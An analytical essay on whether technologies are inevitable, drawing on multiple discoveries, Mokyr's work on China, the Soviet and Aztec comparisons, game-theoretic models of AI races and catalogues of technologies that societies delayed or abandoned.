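Wars have occasionally cut scientists off from each other for years, so researchers can see whether two separated groups keep making the same discoveries. Clancy describes a study of the First World War by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%. The economists found that the titles of papers from the two sides became less alike with every year of the war. When communication resumed, the titles stopped diverging but did not fully converge again.

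Titles are a crude measure of what people discovered, and the war surely changed what each government wanted its scientists to study. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that scientists everywhere follow the same fixed path at the same speed.

The Cold War separation lasted much longer. The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran describe how Andrey Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold developed areas of mathematics in Moscow that received much less attention in the United States. After the Soviet Union opened up, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years. Nobody he had asked in America could help, but Soviet mathematicians had already done extensive work on such problems. American mathematicians also began to cite Soviet papers much more often, so they evidently found results that they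 wanted and didn't have.

Clancy points out that the arrival of Soviet mathematics had no clear effect on the total number of American papers or how often others cited them. One explanation is that the most important results had crossed the Iron Curtain anyway. Another is that Americans had found them independently.

In the Second World War, by contrast, six isolated teams doing secret nuclear research all found the four-factor formula, but they had learned the same pre-war physics and were trying to solve the same problem. To test how much difference that makes, the psychologist Herbert Simon gave eight applied mathematicians a description of some data and asked for a formula that would fit it, without telling them where the problem came from. Five quickly produced the formula for radiation from a hot body that had earned Max Planck a Nobel Prize. They were replaceable because somebody had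 already posed the problem. The Moscow mathematicians had often chosen different problems from the Americans, so their results were harder to replace.

Clancy proposes taking the 100 most-cited Soviet mathematics papers that nobody had communicated to the West and counting how many had a Western counterpart. This would measure the rate of rediscovery for important work, in place of the 10% he had to assume.

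## What separated societies and late inventions show

Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult could both smelt aluminium with electricity in 1886 because other people had already worked out how to generate plenty of it. The people behind other listed multiples, which are discoveries or inventions made independently by more than one person, also shared a stock of knowledge. Mokyr (2001), in *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, therefore argues that multiples show that an invention was highly probable given the knowledge of the time, but not that the knowledge had to arise. He prefers to ask whether people elsewhere would eventually have made a light bulb if the West had never discovered electricity, and his answer is basically no.

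### Knowledge, techniques and choices

Mokyr distinguishes useful knowledge, meaning what people know about regularities in nature, from techniques, which are instructions for exploiting those regularities. Useful knowledge includes both science and a farmer's observation that manure improves a crop. He thinks history could have gone differently at three levels. People might never have acquired the knowledge, turned it into a technique, or adopted the technique.

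The electric telegraph depended on new knowledge. Around 1820, the Danish physicist Hans Christian Oersted found that a wire carrying a current turned a nearby compass needle. Mokyr thinks that what followed, including the telegraphs of Charles Wheatstone and Samuel Morse, was close to inevitable. Without Oersted's discovery, engineers might have signalled through the chemical effects of electricity, as a Catalan scientist had proposed in 1795. Without batteries, they might have kept improving the Chappe semaphore, a chain of towers with movable arms that covered 5,000 miles at its peak.

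People had ether for centuries before they thought to use it as an anaesthetic. Chemists first made it in 1540, but no surgeon operated with it until Crawford Long did in 1842. Patients had always had good reason to want an anaesthetic, and the surgeons who first used ether did not know how it worked.

Mokyr uses radio as an example of selection among competing techniques. By the end of the First World War, engineers had three workable ways of transmitting continuous waves: the oscillating arc, the high-frequency alternator and the vacuum tube. The tube became the standard, and Mokyr sees no obvious technical reason why one of the others couldn't have. He probably overstates this, since tubes could also amplify weak signals. He also cites the religious restrictions that kept the printing press out of Islamic societies for centuries, which are better evidence that people can leave a useful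 technique unused.

Bostrom's conjecture depends on research continuing, and the argument from multiples depends on the necessary knowledge existing. If a technique requires knowledge that has only a 30% chance of arising, the technique has at most a 30% chance of being invented, however many multiples are listed.

Mokyr adds that even if each step in a series is likely, the whole series can be much less likely. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of following the one before, the chance of all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. This assumes people get only one attempt at each step. If they can try again in the next period with the same chance, they will eventually complete all ten, in an average of 10.5 periods instead of 10. The calculation counts against inevitability only if missing a step can close off the path for good. Mokyr thinks people who miss a step may take a different branch, but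 his calculation doesn't measure how often that happens.

Mokyr regards China as the best test case. A Chinese text from the tenth century describes four types of lens, yet China did not develop spectacles, telescopes or microscopes. When Jesuits brought European optics in the seventeenth century, Chinese artisans soon built their own microscopes and magnifying glasses. They evidently had the skill and the interest, so he concludes that they had lacked the knowledge, especially the Greek geometry that European students of lenses had inherited. He doubts that China would ever have developed such instruments on its own, though he thinks it might well have come up with smallpox vaccination, hot-air balloons and aspirin, which need little theory.

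The optical case is persuasive about why China didn't have microscopes in 1600, but much less persuasive that China would never have invented them. After European contact, China was no longer a separate test, so nobody knows what Chinese scholars would have learned on their own in another five hundred years.

Mokyr also accepts that the probability depends on the starting date. He considers Europe's industrial technology rather improbable as seen from 1400, but not as seen from 1800. People asking about an unbuilt machine today are in the position of someone in 1800, because many countries now have modern science. His objection still applies if the machine needs a discovery that nobody has made.

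### Two empires and four continents

Barnett and colleagues reply to Mokyr that separated societies acquired similar knowledge. Their list of similarities between Aztec Mexico and Spain includes irrigation, street grids, currency, terraced fields, dyed cotton cloth, monumental stone buildings, a hereditary nobility and professional armies.

Critics of the essay can list differences just as easily. The Spaniards had steel, guns, ocean-going ships and animal-drawn carts, and the Aztecs had none of these. These differences had enormous consequences when the two societies met.

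The similarities are also less independent than they look. Spain got the zero from India by way of Arabic mathematics, and its crops, alphabet and metalworking came largely from further east too, so it was using discoveries from across a connected hemisphere. The Aztecs also inherited much from earlier Mesoamerican peoples. The comparison is therefore closer to one trial in each hemisphere than to a sample of civilisations.

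Barnett and colleagues also chose the traits after seeing both societies, and described them very broadly. "Currency" covers both Spanish silver coins and the cacao beans that Aztecs used as small change. A fairer test would be to list a hundred Spanish technologies of 1519 without thinking about Mexico, then count how many the Aztecs had. The essay's list could look much the same whether the Aztecs had 20 of them or 80.

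In *No True Scotland*, Maas describes several societies that don't fit the usual pattern. Cahokia, a city near modern St Louis, dominated a complex, hierarchical society that had no writing. The Indus Valley civilisation had cities, trade and a script, but apparently a much more equal social structure than other early states. Subsistence farmers in Neolithic Britain built Silbury Hill, an artificial mound about as old as the pyramids of Giza. One archaeologist estimated in 1974 that building it took at least as large a share of their output as the United States was then spending on space from its own. In central Amazonia, people cultivated a forest at least the size of France.

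These cases are good evidence against Barnett and colleagues' statement that certain technological and social structures "must emerge at given developmental stages". They are weaker evidence about machines, since a society without kings might still invent the loom. And because Maas picked them for being surprising, they can't show how common divergence is.

Kelly's *Convergence* (2010) makes a stronger case for similarity. People in the Americas and in Southeast Asia independently invented the blowgun, and both groups padded the dart with fibre, poisoned its tip and carried it in a quill. Both also aimed in the same odd way, holding the blowgun near the mouth and moving the far end in small circles. The archaeologist John Rowe listed 60 innovations common to the ancient Mediterranean and the high Andes, including reed boats and bronze mirrors with handles.

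Kelly also used a catalogue by another archaeologist, John Troeng, which lists 53 prehistoric innovations that arose separately in Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia and Australia. People in the Americas also developed 22 of them. With a statistician's help, Kelly compared the order in which the innovations appeared in each region. The correlation was 0.93 for the first three regions and 0.85 for all four, where 1 would mean an identical order.

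A rough sequence would give nearly the same result as a fixed one. Suppose 53 innovations fell into four eras of about equal size, and their order within each era was random. The orders in any two regions would still have an average correlation of about 0.94, because everything from an earlier era would come before everything from a later one. Kelly's figures are therefore much stronger evidence for "fire long before pottery" than for any particular order among inventions of the same period. Part of the order is also mechanical, as Kelly says, because nobody can make textiles without thread. The catalogue contains only innovations that recurred, so we can't use it to estimate what share of all innovations did.

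These criticisms do little to weaken the evidence from farming. Kelly reports the current consensus that people invented it six times. They started from different wild plants in regions with little or no contact, and archaeologists can date the remains, so the finding doesn't depend on a loose resemblance between two empires. But the dates differ by thousands of years. People in the Fertile Crescent were farming more than 10,000 years ago, while people in eastern North America domesticated their first crops about 5,000 years ago.

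Writing is a slightly weaker case for inevitability. People invented it separately in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica, and perhaps in Egypt, which is too many times to be chance. However, the Inca governed millions of people with records made of knotted cords, so large societies seem to invent writing often but can sometimes do without it.

Comparing many societies at once partly avoids the problem of hand-picked pairs. The NESS (2021), a science blog, describes a study that tried to predict advances in military technology. World population and key earlier technologies, such as the bit and bridle, helped to predict them, but the population of an individual state did not. This supports the idea that inventions depend on their prerequisites. It also suggests that states learned from each other or competed in arms races, in which case they don't count as separate trials.

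### Replaying the tape

In 1989, the biologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. He thought even a tiny early change would lead evolution somewhere radically different. In *Are technologies inevitable*, Matt Clancy asks whether technology would also develop differently if history were rerun, and argues both sides.

His case for strong path dependence starts with history's small replays, such as wars that cut scientists off from each other. He thinks these show at least a noticeable effect. He then points to the number of possible combinations. A thousand components can form about 500,000 pairs, 166 million groups of three and 8 trillion groups of five. Inventors try only a few of these, and some of those get an early lead that keeps growing.

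The economist W. Brian Arthur, whom Snarkmarket quotes, explained how such a lead can last. As more people adopt a complex technology, they gain experience with it and improve it, which attracts more adopters. A standard illustration is an urn with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of red balls settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and depends largely on a few early draws.

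The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue, against Arthur, that markets generally pick the best technology available. Mokyr thinks the two economists may often be right, but points out that people can choose only among techniques that somebody has already thought of. Lock-in of this kind also concerns which version of a technology wins, since radio would have existed whether engineers had settled on the tube or the arc.

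Clancy then gives reasons why a replay might not differ so much. The useful part of the landscape may be small, however many combinations there are. People can probably discover the same regularities in nature by many routes, and human inventors can look much further ahead than evolution. He also mentions growth models in which better technologies become a shrinking share of all combinations, but inventors' ability to search the combinations still produces exponential growth.

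He concludes that major technological paradigms would tend to appear eventually, but that their timing, order and details could vary a great deal. Policies to steer technology could therefore have a large influence. He is arguing for eventuality without policy resistance, and the evidence from farming fits that view well.

Clancy and Mokyr disagree mainly about whether scientific knowledge is there for anyone to find. Mokyr says that once Europeans had good enough ships, somebody would have reached America even without Columbus, because America was already there. He isn't sure the same is true of germ theory or electromagnetism. Aeroplanes fly reliably, which is some reason to think physicists have found something real. But a regularity can exist without anyone looking for it, and most societies never studied electricity.

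Clancy and Mokyr disagree less than it first appears. Clancy assumes a world where technological improvement is already the rule, which he calls "hardly a given", and Mokyr mostly doubts that such a world had to come about. Someone could agree with both by expecting modern societies to find the major technologies while thinking humanity was lucky that modern societies arose.

### How long do inventions wait?

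Barnett and colleagues cite GPT-4 to show that invention follows quickly, because it appeared two years after they think there was enough computing power for it. They estimated that date from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue. But GPT-4 also needed an enormous amount of text and the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Its chips descended from video game processors, so demand for better graphics helped determine when enough computing power was available. Several rich companies were also already trying to train larger models, so one would expect a short wait.

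Other inventions took much longer. The flying shuttle of 1733 let a weaver send the thread across the loom by pulling a cord. People had been weaving for thousands of years, yet the historian Anton Howes found no technological, economic, legal or social barrier to making it earlier, according to The Roots of Progress' *Why did it take so long*. Howes also asked why nobody built the optical telegraph sooner and, according to Progress Forum's summary, attributed the delay to a shortage of inventors rather than to science, demand or materials.

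That explanation could account for both the short waits and the long ones. A technology that thousands of well-paid engineers are looking for may appear within a couple of years of becoming possible, while one that nobody is looking for may take centuries. It also means the prerequisites alone don't determine when a technology appears.

Barnett and colleagues can point to more systematic evidence. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports that the engineer Brian Potter used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to assess whether a wide range of inventions could have come earlier, and that most could not. Neatorama's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) lists some of his exceptions, including the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the turbojet, and notes that the answers depend heavily on what counts as "plausible".

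| Invention | When it was arguably possible | When somebody made it | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2020 | 2022 | 2 years |
| Turbojet | 1920s | 1937 | 8 to 17 years |
| Wright brothers' aeroplane | late 1880s | 1903 | 15 years |
| Surgery under ether | 1540 | 1842 | 300 years |
| Flying shuttle | possibly antiquity | 1733 | possibly thousands of years |

Potter's exceptions also include the Japanese surgeon Hanaoka Seishū, who operated under general anaesthesia in 1804, about four decades before surgeons in the West. His case supports both sides, because it shows that people in a largely closed country could find the same solution and that patients elsewhere could have had it much sooner.

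Hindsight can make these waits look longer or shorter than they were. The Roots of Progress points out that bicycles seem very late until one learns how much they depend on good bearings. Marginal Revolution notes that further research sometimes turns up a missing precursor. The wait for ether also depends on where one starts counting. It is 300 years from the first ether, but only 43 from 1799, when the chemist Humphry Davy suggested using nitrous oxide in surgery.

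One could measure the wait as the date of the invention minus the date of its last prerequisite. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* describes a project that could supply many of the dates, because it places major inventions on a timeline and links them to the earlier ones they relied on. To limit hindsight, engineers could list what a device needs without knowing when it appeared, while historians date each item from independent records. Craftsmen could then try to build simple devices, such as the flying shuttle, using only the tools and materials available when the last prerequisite appeared.

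The sample also has to include inventions that nobody has made yet. Suppose 100 devices became possible in 1900, and each had a 1% chance per year of being invented. By 1950, people would have made about 39 of them, after an average wait of 23 years. A historian who looked only at those 39 would think that inventions come fairly quickly once they are possible, although the true average wait is 100 years. Researchers can correct for this by counting the other 61 as still waiting, as medical statisticians do with patients who haven't relapsed. No historian can list every device that was possible in 1900 but that nobody thought of. Researchers could, however, list things now that look feasible but don't exist, and check the list every ten years.

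## The argument that someone else will build it

Technologies that many people are looking for seem to arrive quickly, and rivals often look for the same thing because each is afraid of being without it. Probably the most common argument for inevitability starts from that fear:

1. The technology gives a large advantage to whoever has it.
2. At least one actor that could build it will want to.
3. Those who abstain lose ground to those who do not.
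4. Nobody can bind all the actors who could build it.
5. So somebody will build it.

Barnett and colleagues expect any nation that doesn't adopt AI to fall far behind the rest of the world. They also expect companies that ignore full automation to lose out to competitors until they adapt.

### Competition and selection

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has the best account of why the argument might be right. He developed it in his academic work on technological determinism and explained it in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Dafoe recalls a historian's saying that technology doesn't force anyone to do anything; it only opens a door. He agrees that it opens a door, but adds that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

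People can live almost any way they like on a small scale and for a while. But every way of living needs resources, so it eventually competes with others. If one group adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger, its neighbours must either copy it or gradually lose land, trade and people to it. After enough centuries, most surviving societies will be ones that adopted useful technology, even if hardly anybody wanted that outcome.

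This resembles natural selection, except that people can foresee the danger. Dafoe borrows the term "vicarious selection" from an aviation historian, who pointed out that engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing one aeroplane after another. Governments can likewise imagine losing a war and reform before they fight one, so competition can shape even a country that has been at peace for generations.

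Dafoe's main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for some 250 years, the government brought gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns. In 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and said he would return the next year with more ships. After about 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Dafoe probably exaggerates when he says that Japan lost the technology of firearms, since some gunsmiths went on working throughout. But the country certainly fell far behind in weapons, and after Perry's visit it was no longer free to stay behind.

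The account applies best over long periods and where competition is severe. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, suggests that Japan could hold out for so long only because it was an island, and that a state on the Asian steppe would have had much less choice. He also doubts that Britain, with nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, plans its housing to avoid an invasion. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a lot, but thinks the fear of falling behind an adversary still strongly influences domestic politics. He adds that local power stations suited Britain's taste for local government until the Second World War made them too expensive. But Parliament had already ordered a national grid in 1926, so ordinary economics seems to have driven much of the change in peacetime.

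Dafoe's mechanism explains why a society can't easily refuse a technology that its rivals have, but not why the first society builds it. Perry could threaten Japan with steamships only because someone had already built them. The Tokugawa policy also lasted for about two centuries, which is a very long delay by the standards of anyone who wants a pause.

### How well the premises hold

An advantage over rivals has to last long enough to matter. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) examines the case for racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that the first owner would gain a decisive military advantage only if superintelligence brought a sudden leap in power and could defeat an enemy's nuclear deterrent. If AI improved gradually, other states would keep up. An article in Lawfare makes a similar point about AI in general, where knowledge leaks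 and competitors quickly copy it.

A country that can cheaply copy its rivals' technology loses less by waiting, which weakens the argument because abstaining is less dangerous. But copying also strengthens the argument, because more countries could then build the technology, and it is harder to bind them all to an agreement not to.

The claim that some capable actor will want to go ahead is easy to believe, because it takes only one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) calls this the unilateralist's curse. If people disagree about what is safe, the least cautious of them may decide for everyone. The paper cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If each of the 72 projects had an independent 5% chance of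 ignoring a good reason to stop, the chance that at least one would ignore it is 1 − 0.95⁷², or more than 97%. If only three of the projects had the money and skill to finish, however, the chance that one of those three would ignore it is 14%. The strength of the argument therefore depends mainly on how many reckless actors are also capable.

Those who abstain from a technology may not always lose ground. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, argues that societies can resist incentives for a while, even though its writer is a technological determinist by most people's standards. One of its examples is the Amish, who still exist despite the pressures of modern life. The example is weak because the Amish live inside a powerful state that defends them with technology they would refuse, but it shows that abstaining is less of a disadvantage when someone else provides protection.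 Abstaining from research is also less of a disadvantage than abstaining from use. For example, people in most countries can fly even though their country has never designed a jet engine.

A ban on a technology is useless only if binding most of the actors would achieve almost nothing. Showing that nobody can bind every actor is not enough. That is true of most technologies, because no world government exists and even strict national laws have gaps.

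### From any one to all

Suppose ten laboratories are working independently to build the same machine, each with a hazard rate of 0.2 a year, or roughly a one-in-five yearly chance of success. Their combined rate is 10 × 0.2 = 2 a year, so the expected wait for the first success is half a year. (A rate can exceed 1 because it is the average number of successes there would be in a year if the race restarted after each one.) With n laboratories still working, the expected wait is 1/(0.2n) years.

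| Laboratories that stop | Combined hazard rate | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 a year | 0.5 years |
| One | 1.8 a year | 0.56 years |
| Five | 1.0 a year | 1 year |
| Nine | 0.2 a year | 5 years |
| All ten | 0 | The machine never arrives |

If one of the ten laboratories stops, the machine arrives about 20 days later. Each of the ten directors can therefore truthfully say that stopping their own laboratory would make hardly any difference.

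Even if any one of the ten could stop without preventing the machine from being built, it doesn't follow that the machine would still be built if all ten stopped. In most elections, any one voter could have stayed at home without changing the result, but the result would not have been the same if every voter had.

Adding up the individual effects also understates the joint effect. Nine delays of 20 days come to about half a year, but when nine laboratories stop together, the delay is four and a half years. So an agreement that some laboratories don't join can still gain a good deal of time.

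A defender of inevitability can object that the ten laboratories are not independent. When one closes, its engineers and investors may move to another. If all of them moved, the combined rate would stay at 2 a year until the last laboratory closed. An agreement that stopped nine laboratories would then be worthless, while one that stopped all ten would be extremely valuable. But laboratories can depend on each other's published results, in which case stopping a few would slow the rest. The effect of a partial agreement depends on whether money and staff move more easily than ideas do.

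A better objection is that there is usually an eleventh laboratory that would continue if the other ten stopped. Suppose its rate is only 0.02 a year. The machine will still arrive, but the expected wait will be 50 years instead of about six months.

The outsider's chances may also improve. Dafoe thinks that some breakthroughs in AI had to wait for cheap computing, and that any doctoral student can experiment once computing is cheap enough. If the outsider's rate stayed at 0.02, the machine would have an even chance of arriving within about 35 years. If the rate doubled every five years, it would have an even chance of arriving within about 13 years. The ten laboratories could then still gain more than a decade by stopping, but not the half-century they could expect if the rate stayed constant.

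### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Whether everyone might abstain depends on what each side gains by racing while the others hold back. Game theorists model this with two standard games. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In a stag hunt, racing is better only if the other side races too. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, but a hunter who waits for the stag alone goes hungry.

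*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and disputes it, arguing in part that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence would be a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma.

A small change in the stakes can turn one game into the other. Suppose two equally capable countries could each build a powerful machine. Winning is worth 1 to a country, losing is worth −1, and each gets 0 if both pause. If either country races, there is a 15% chance of a disaster that ruins both, with a loss of C for each. The 15% comes from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which bases it loosely on surveys of AI researchers. The rest of the example is simpler than the paper's model.

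| What a country gets on average | If C = 2 | If C = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 0 | 0 |
| It races while the other pauses | 0.55 | −0.65 |
| Both countries race | −0.30 | −1.50 |
| It pauses while the other races | −1.15 | −2.35 |

When C is 2, a country does better by racing whether its rival pauses (0.55 rather than 0) or races (−0.30 rather than −1.15), so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When C is 10, a country still does better by racing if it expects its rival to race, but does better by pausing if it expects its rival to pause, so the game is a stag hunt. The game changes from one to the other when C is 0.85/0.15, meaning a disaster is about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good.

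A country in the stag hunt will pause only if it thinks the probability that its rival will also pause is at least 5.7/C, which is 57% when C is 10 and 11% when C is 50. Katzke and Futerman are therefore right that an agreement doesn't need perfect inspections, and that it needs less trust the more dangerous a race is. But 57% is a high level of trust for two hostile governments. If losing were five times as bad as winning is good, perhaps because the winner would conquer the loser, the required probability when C is 10 would rise to 80%. The assumption that the winner gets overwhelming power gives countries a reason to avoid a race, but it also makes pausing alone more dangerous.

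Roussel and colleagues study four of the factors that decide which game two rivals are playing: the size of the lead, how much the winner gains over the loser, the harm from losing control, and how uncertain everyone is about whether and how anyone could build the machine. In their model, the temptation to race is greatest when rivals are nearly level. It weakens when the loser can share some of the benefits. Moderate uncertainty also weakens it, because neither side can be confident of winning. They also find cases where the leader prefers to pause but the country behind keeps going because it sees a chance to overtake. If a disaster would be harmful enough, a country does best to pause even while its rival races. For example, if a second racer raised the risk in the table from 15% to 25%, joining the race would stop being worthwhile once C passed 8.5.

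Nobody has measured C for any real technology, and for most inventions it is close to zero. Building a better loom doesn't put a country at risk of ruin. Both sides usually end up richer if both adopt it, so there is no dilemma and Dafoe's mechanism works without much resistance. The competition argument is much less convincing for a technology that might destroy the winner, which is how many supporters of an AI pause see superintelligence.

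Cooperation can also be easier when the players meet repeatedly. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that a prisoner's dilemma can then come to resemble a stag hunt, because the players can punish cheating and return favours. This works for two companies that release a new product every year, but it would not work in a race to build a machine that made its first owner permanently dominant, because there would be no later round in which to punish anyone.

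### When expecting a race starts one

In a stag hunt, people's expectations can decide the outcome. Robert Merton, the sociologist who studied multiples, described the general pattern in a 1948 article called "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy". He imagined a sound bank whose depositors hear a false rumour that it is about to fail. Because they believe the rumour, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails.

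Suppose each of the ten laboratories has a hazard rate of 0.02 per year if it expects the others to hold back, but 0.2 if it expects them to race. If they all expect restraint, the expected wait for the machine is five years. If a popular writer persuades them all that a race has begun, it falls to six months. The machine then probably arrives soon, and the writer seems to have been right. But its arrival shows only that it comes quickly when laboratories expect a race, not that it would have come as soon whatever they believed. Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the king whose parents brought about a prophecy by trying to escape it.

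The atomic bomb is a partial example. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Many scientists later worked on the American bomb because they feared a German one. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and gave up control of its uranium research. German physicists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. In late 1944, an Allied mission found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little they had achieved.

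The prediction that Germany would get the bomb was wrong, but it helped fulfil the more general prediction that somebody would get it, which came true by 1945. The American effort also alarmed others. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, guessed that the work had become secret, and urged Stalin to start work on a bomb.

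Fear of Germany can't fully explain the American bomb, because the Americans kept working on it after they learned that Germany was not close to having one, and they tested it two months after Germany surrendered. By then they had spent most of the money and were still fighting Japan. Physicists in several countries had known about fission since 1939, so somebody might well have built a bomb eventually without the fear of Germany. But it is much less likely that a country at peace would have spent two billion dollars on one by 1945.

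Beliefs can also set the pace of a technology when there is no enemy. In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He predicted that this would continue for another decade, and in 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years. Dafoe cites Moore's law as one of the remarkably steady trends that are hard to explain as the sum of what individuals want. But from the 1990s the industry used the forecast as a timetable, publishing roadmaps that listed what chipmakers and their suppliers would have to achieve, and by when, to keep up with it. A new chip factory needs lenses, chemicals and measuring tools to be ready at the same time, so a lens-maker who expected everyone else to meet the date had good reason to meet it too.

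Predictions of inevitability can also attract money. *The inevitability fetish*, an essay critical of the AI industry, argues that technology companies insist AI is inevitable because they need investors to pay for it and would be less able to build it without the money. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes companies promoting the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is clearly racing to superintelligence, but they warn that it may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold.

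Defenders of inevitability have a good reply. They say incentives drive the adoption of technology, whatever anyone says about it. A mill-owner who had never heard of technological determinism would still have bought a loom that halved his costs. Nor can confident predictions make an unprofitable technology succeed. In the 1960s, airlines around the world reserved Concordes because they expected supersonic travel to become normal, but only two airlines ever bought any. Moore's law held only while it was physically possible. Engineers had also expected chips' clock speeds to keep rising, but these levelled off in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* reports that people who want the United States to race usually make a similar argument, claiming that China would race anyway.

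The reply is correct if the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side then does better by racing, whatever it expects the other to do. In a stag hunt, the better choice depends on what each side expects of the other. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a government sees a 10% risk of losing control of a machine if it builds one, and a 20% risk that a rival will build one if it doesn't. It fears both outcomes equally, so it builds the machine. If a treaty or better intelligence reduced the 20% to 5%, the government would hold back, even though it still feared both outcomes equally.

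Wartime Germany is evidence against the view that incentives are enough. Its leaders were fighting for survival, so they had as strong a reason as anyone to want an atomic bomb, and they had some of the world's best physicists. But they put few resources into it because they didn't believe anybody could finish one before the war ended.

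## Technologies that were delayed, paused or left unbuilt

Research on nuclear weapons started slowly in the Second World War, although several governments had strong reasons to hurry. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, includes this delay in *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, its list of technologies that somebody seemingly had a large incentive to pursue but didn't. The group is one of several collectors of such cases, which are the closest thing to a direct test of the policy-resistance claim.

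### Collecting what nobody built

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has the longest collection, with about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though he says that many need much more investigation. He describes about twenty in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned "death dust", a radiological weapon. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early national computer network. The reasons vary widely. England, for example, went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

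In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts (2022) gives a shorter list, limited to valuable technologies that she thinks people slowed down because they worried about safety or ethics. In one of her examples, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. She concludes that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces pushing them are weaker than most people think.

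AI Impacts later narrowed the search again. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which an actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall on somebody else. That excludes a company that drops a product because it would lose money. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher there, has investigated three cases:

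- Geoengineering, here meaning deliberate cooling of the planet, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, at about a thousandth of that cost.
- Countries that restrict nuclear power give up perhaps $1 billion to $10 billion a year, along with 1,000 to 10,000 lives.
- Challenge trials deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. They might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, and the group's table puts the cost of doing without them at 100,000 lives or more.

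These are gains to the whole world or a whole country, and the people making the decision would have received only a small part of them. A country that cooled the planet would share the benefit with everybody else. Pfizer would not obviously have earned more by selling its vaccine two months earlier, since demand wasn't changing that quickly. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the biggest reason for doubting that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation, and that seems right. If a potential builder could expect only a thousandth of the benefit, the headline figure overstates the temptation by a factor of a thousand.

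### Missing cases, and cases that don't belong

Maas thinks his list is probably too short, because histories cover weapons that were built and used far more than those a committee rejected, and some rejections may never have been recorded. He also thinks people misread the cases they do know about. When a state gives up a powerful technology, they tend to assume that the technology would never have worked, and that the state would have raced to build it if it could have.

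But the list could easily be too long as well, because some entries may be technologies that nobody badly wanted or that nobody could get to work. Maas includes Project West Ford, an American plan to bounce radio signals off half a billion copper needles in orbit. The Air Force launched the needles in 1963, and the project ended mainly because communications satellites did the job better. He also includes Excalibur, an X-ray laser meant to shoot down missiles, and attributes its end to worries about risk and treaties, though its disappointing tests surely contributed.

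Electric cars are another doubtful example. They were common in America around 1900, and Maas says they declined because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine. Gietelink Oldenziel, commenting on the essay, thinks batteries are a much likelier cause. The energy batteries store per unit of weight rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone, so the batteries of 1910 must have been far worse. Fashion may have had some effect, but it would have needed to be very strong to matter as much as the cars' limited range.

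A little arithmetic shows how much these two errors matter. Let q be the share of listed cases in which restraint really stopped something that people wanted, and let v be the share of all such cases that left enough of a record to get onto the list. The true number of cases is then

160 × q / v.

If only 10% of the list's 160 entries are genuine and the list includes 80% of all genuine cases, there are 20 genuine cases in total. If 80% of the entries are genuine and the list includes only 20% of all genuine cases, there are 640. Nobody knows either percentage, so we can learn very little from the count of 160 about how often restraint works.

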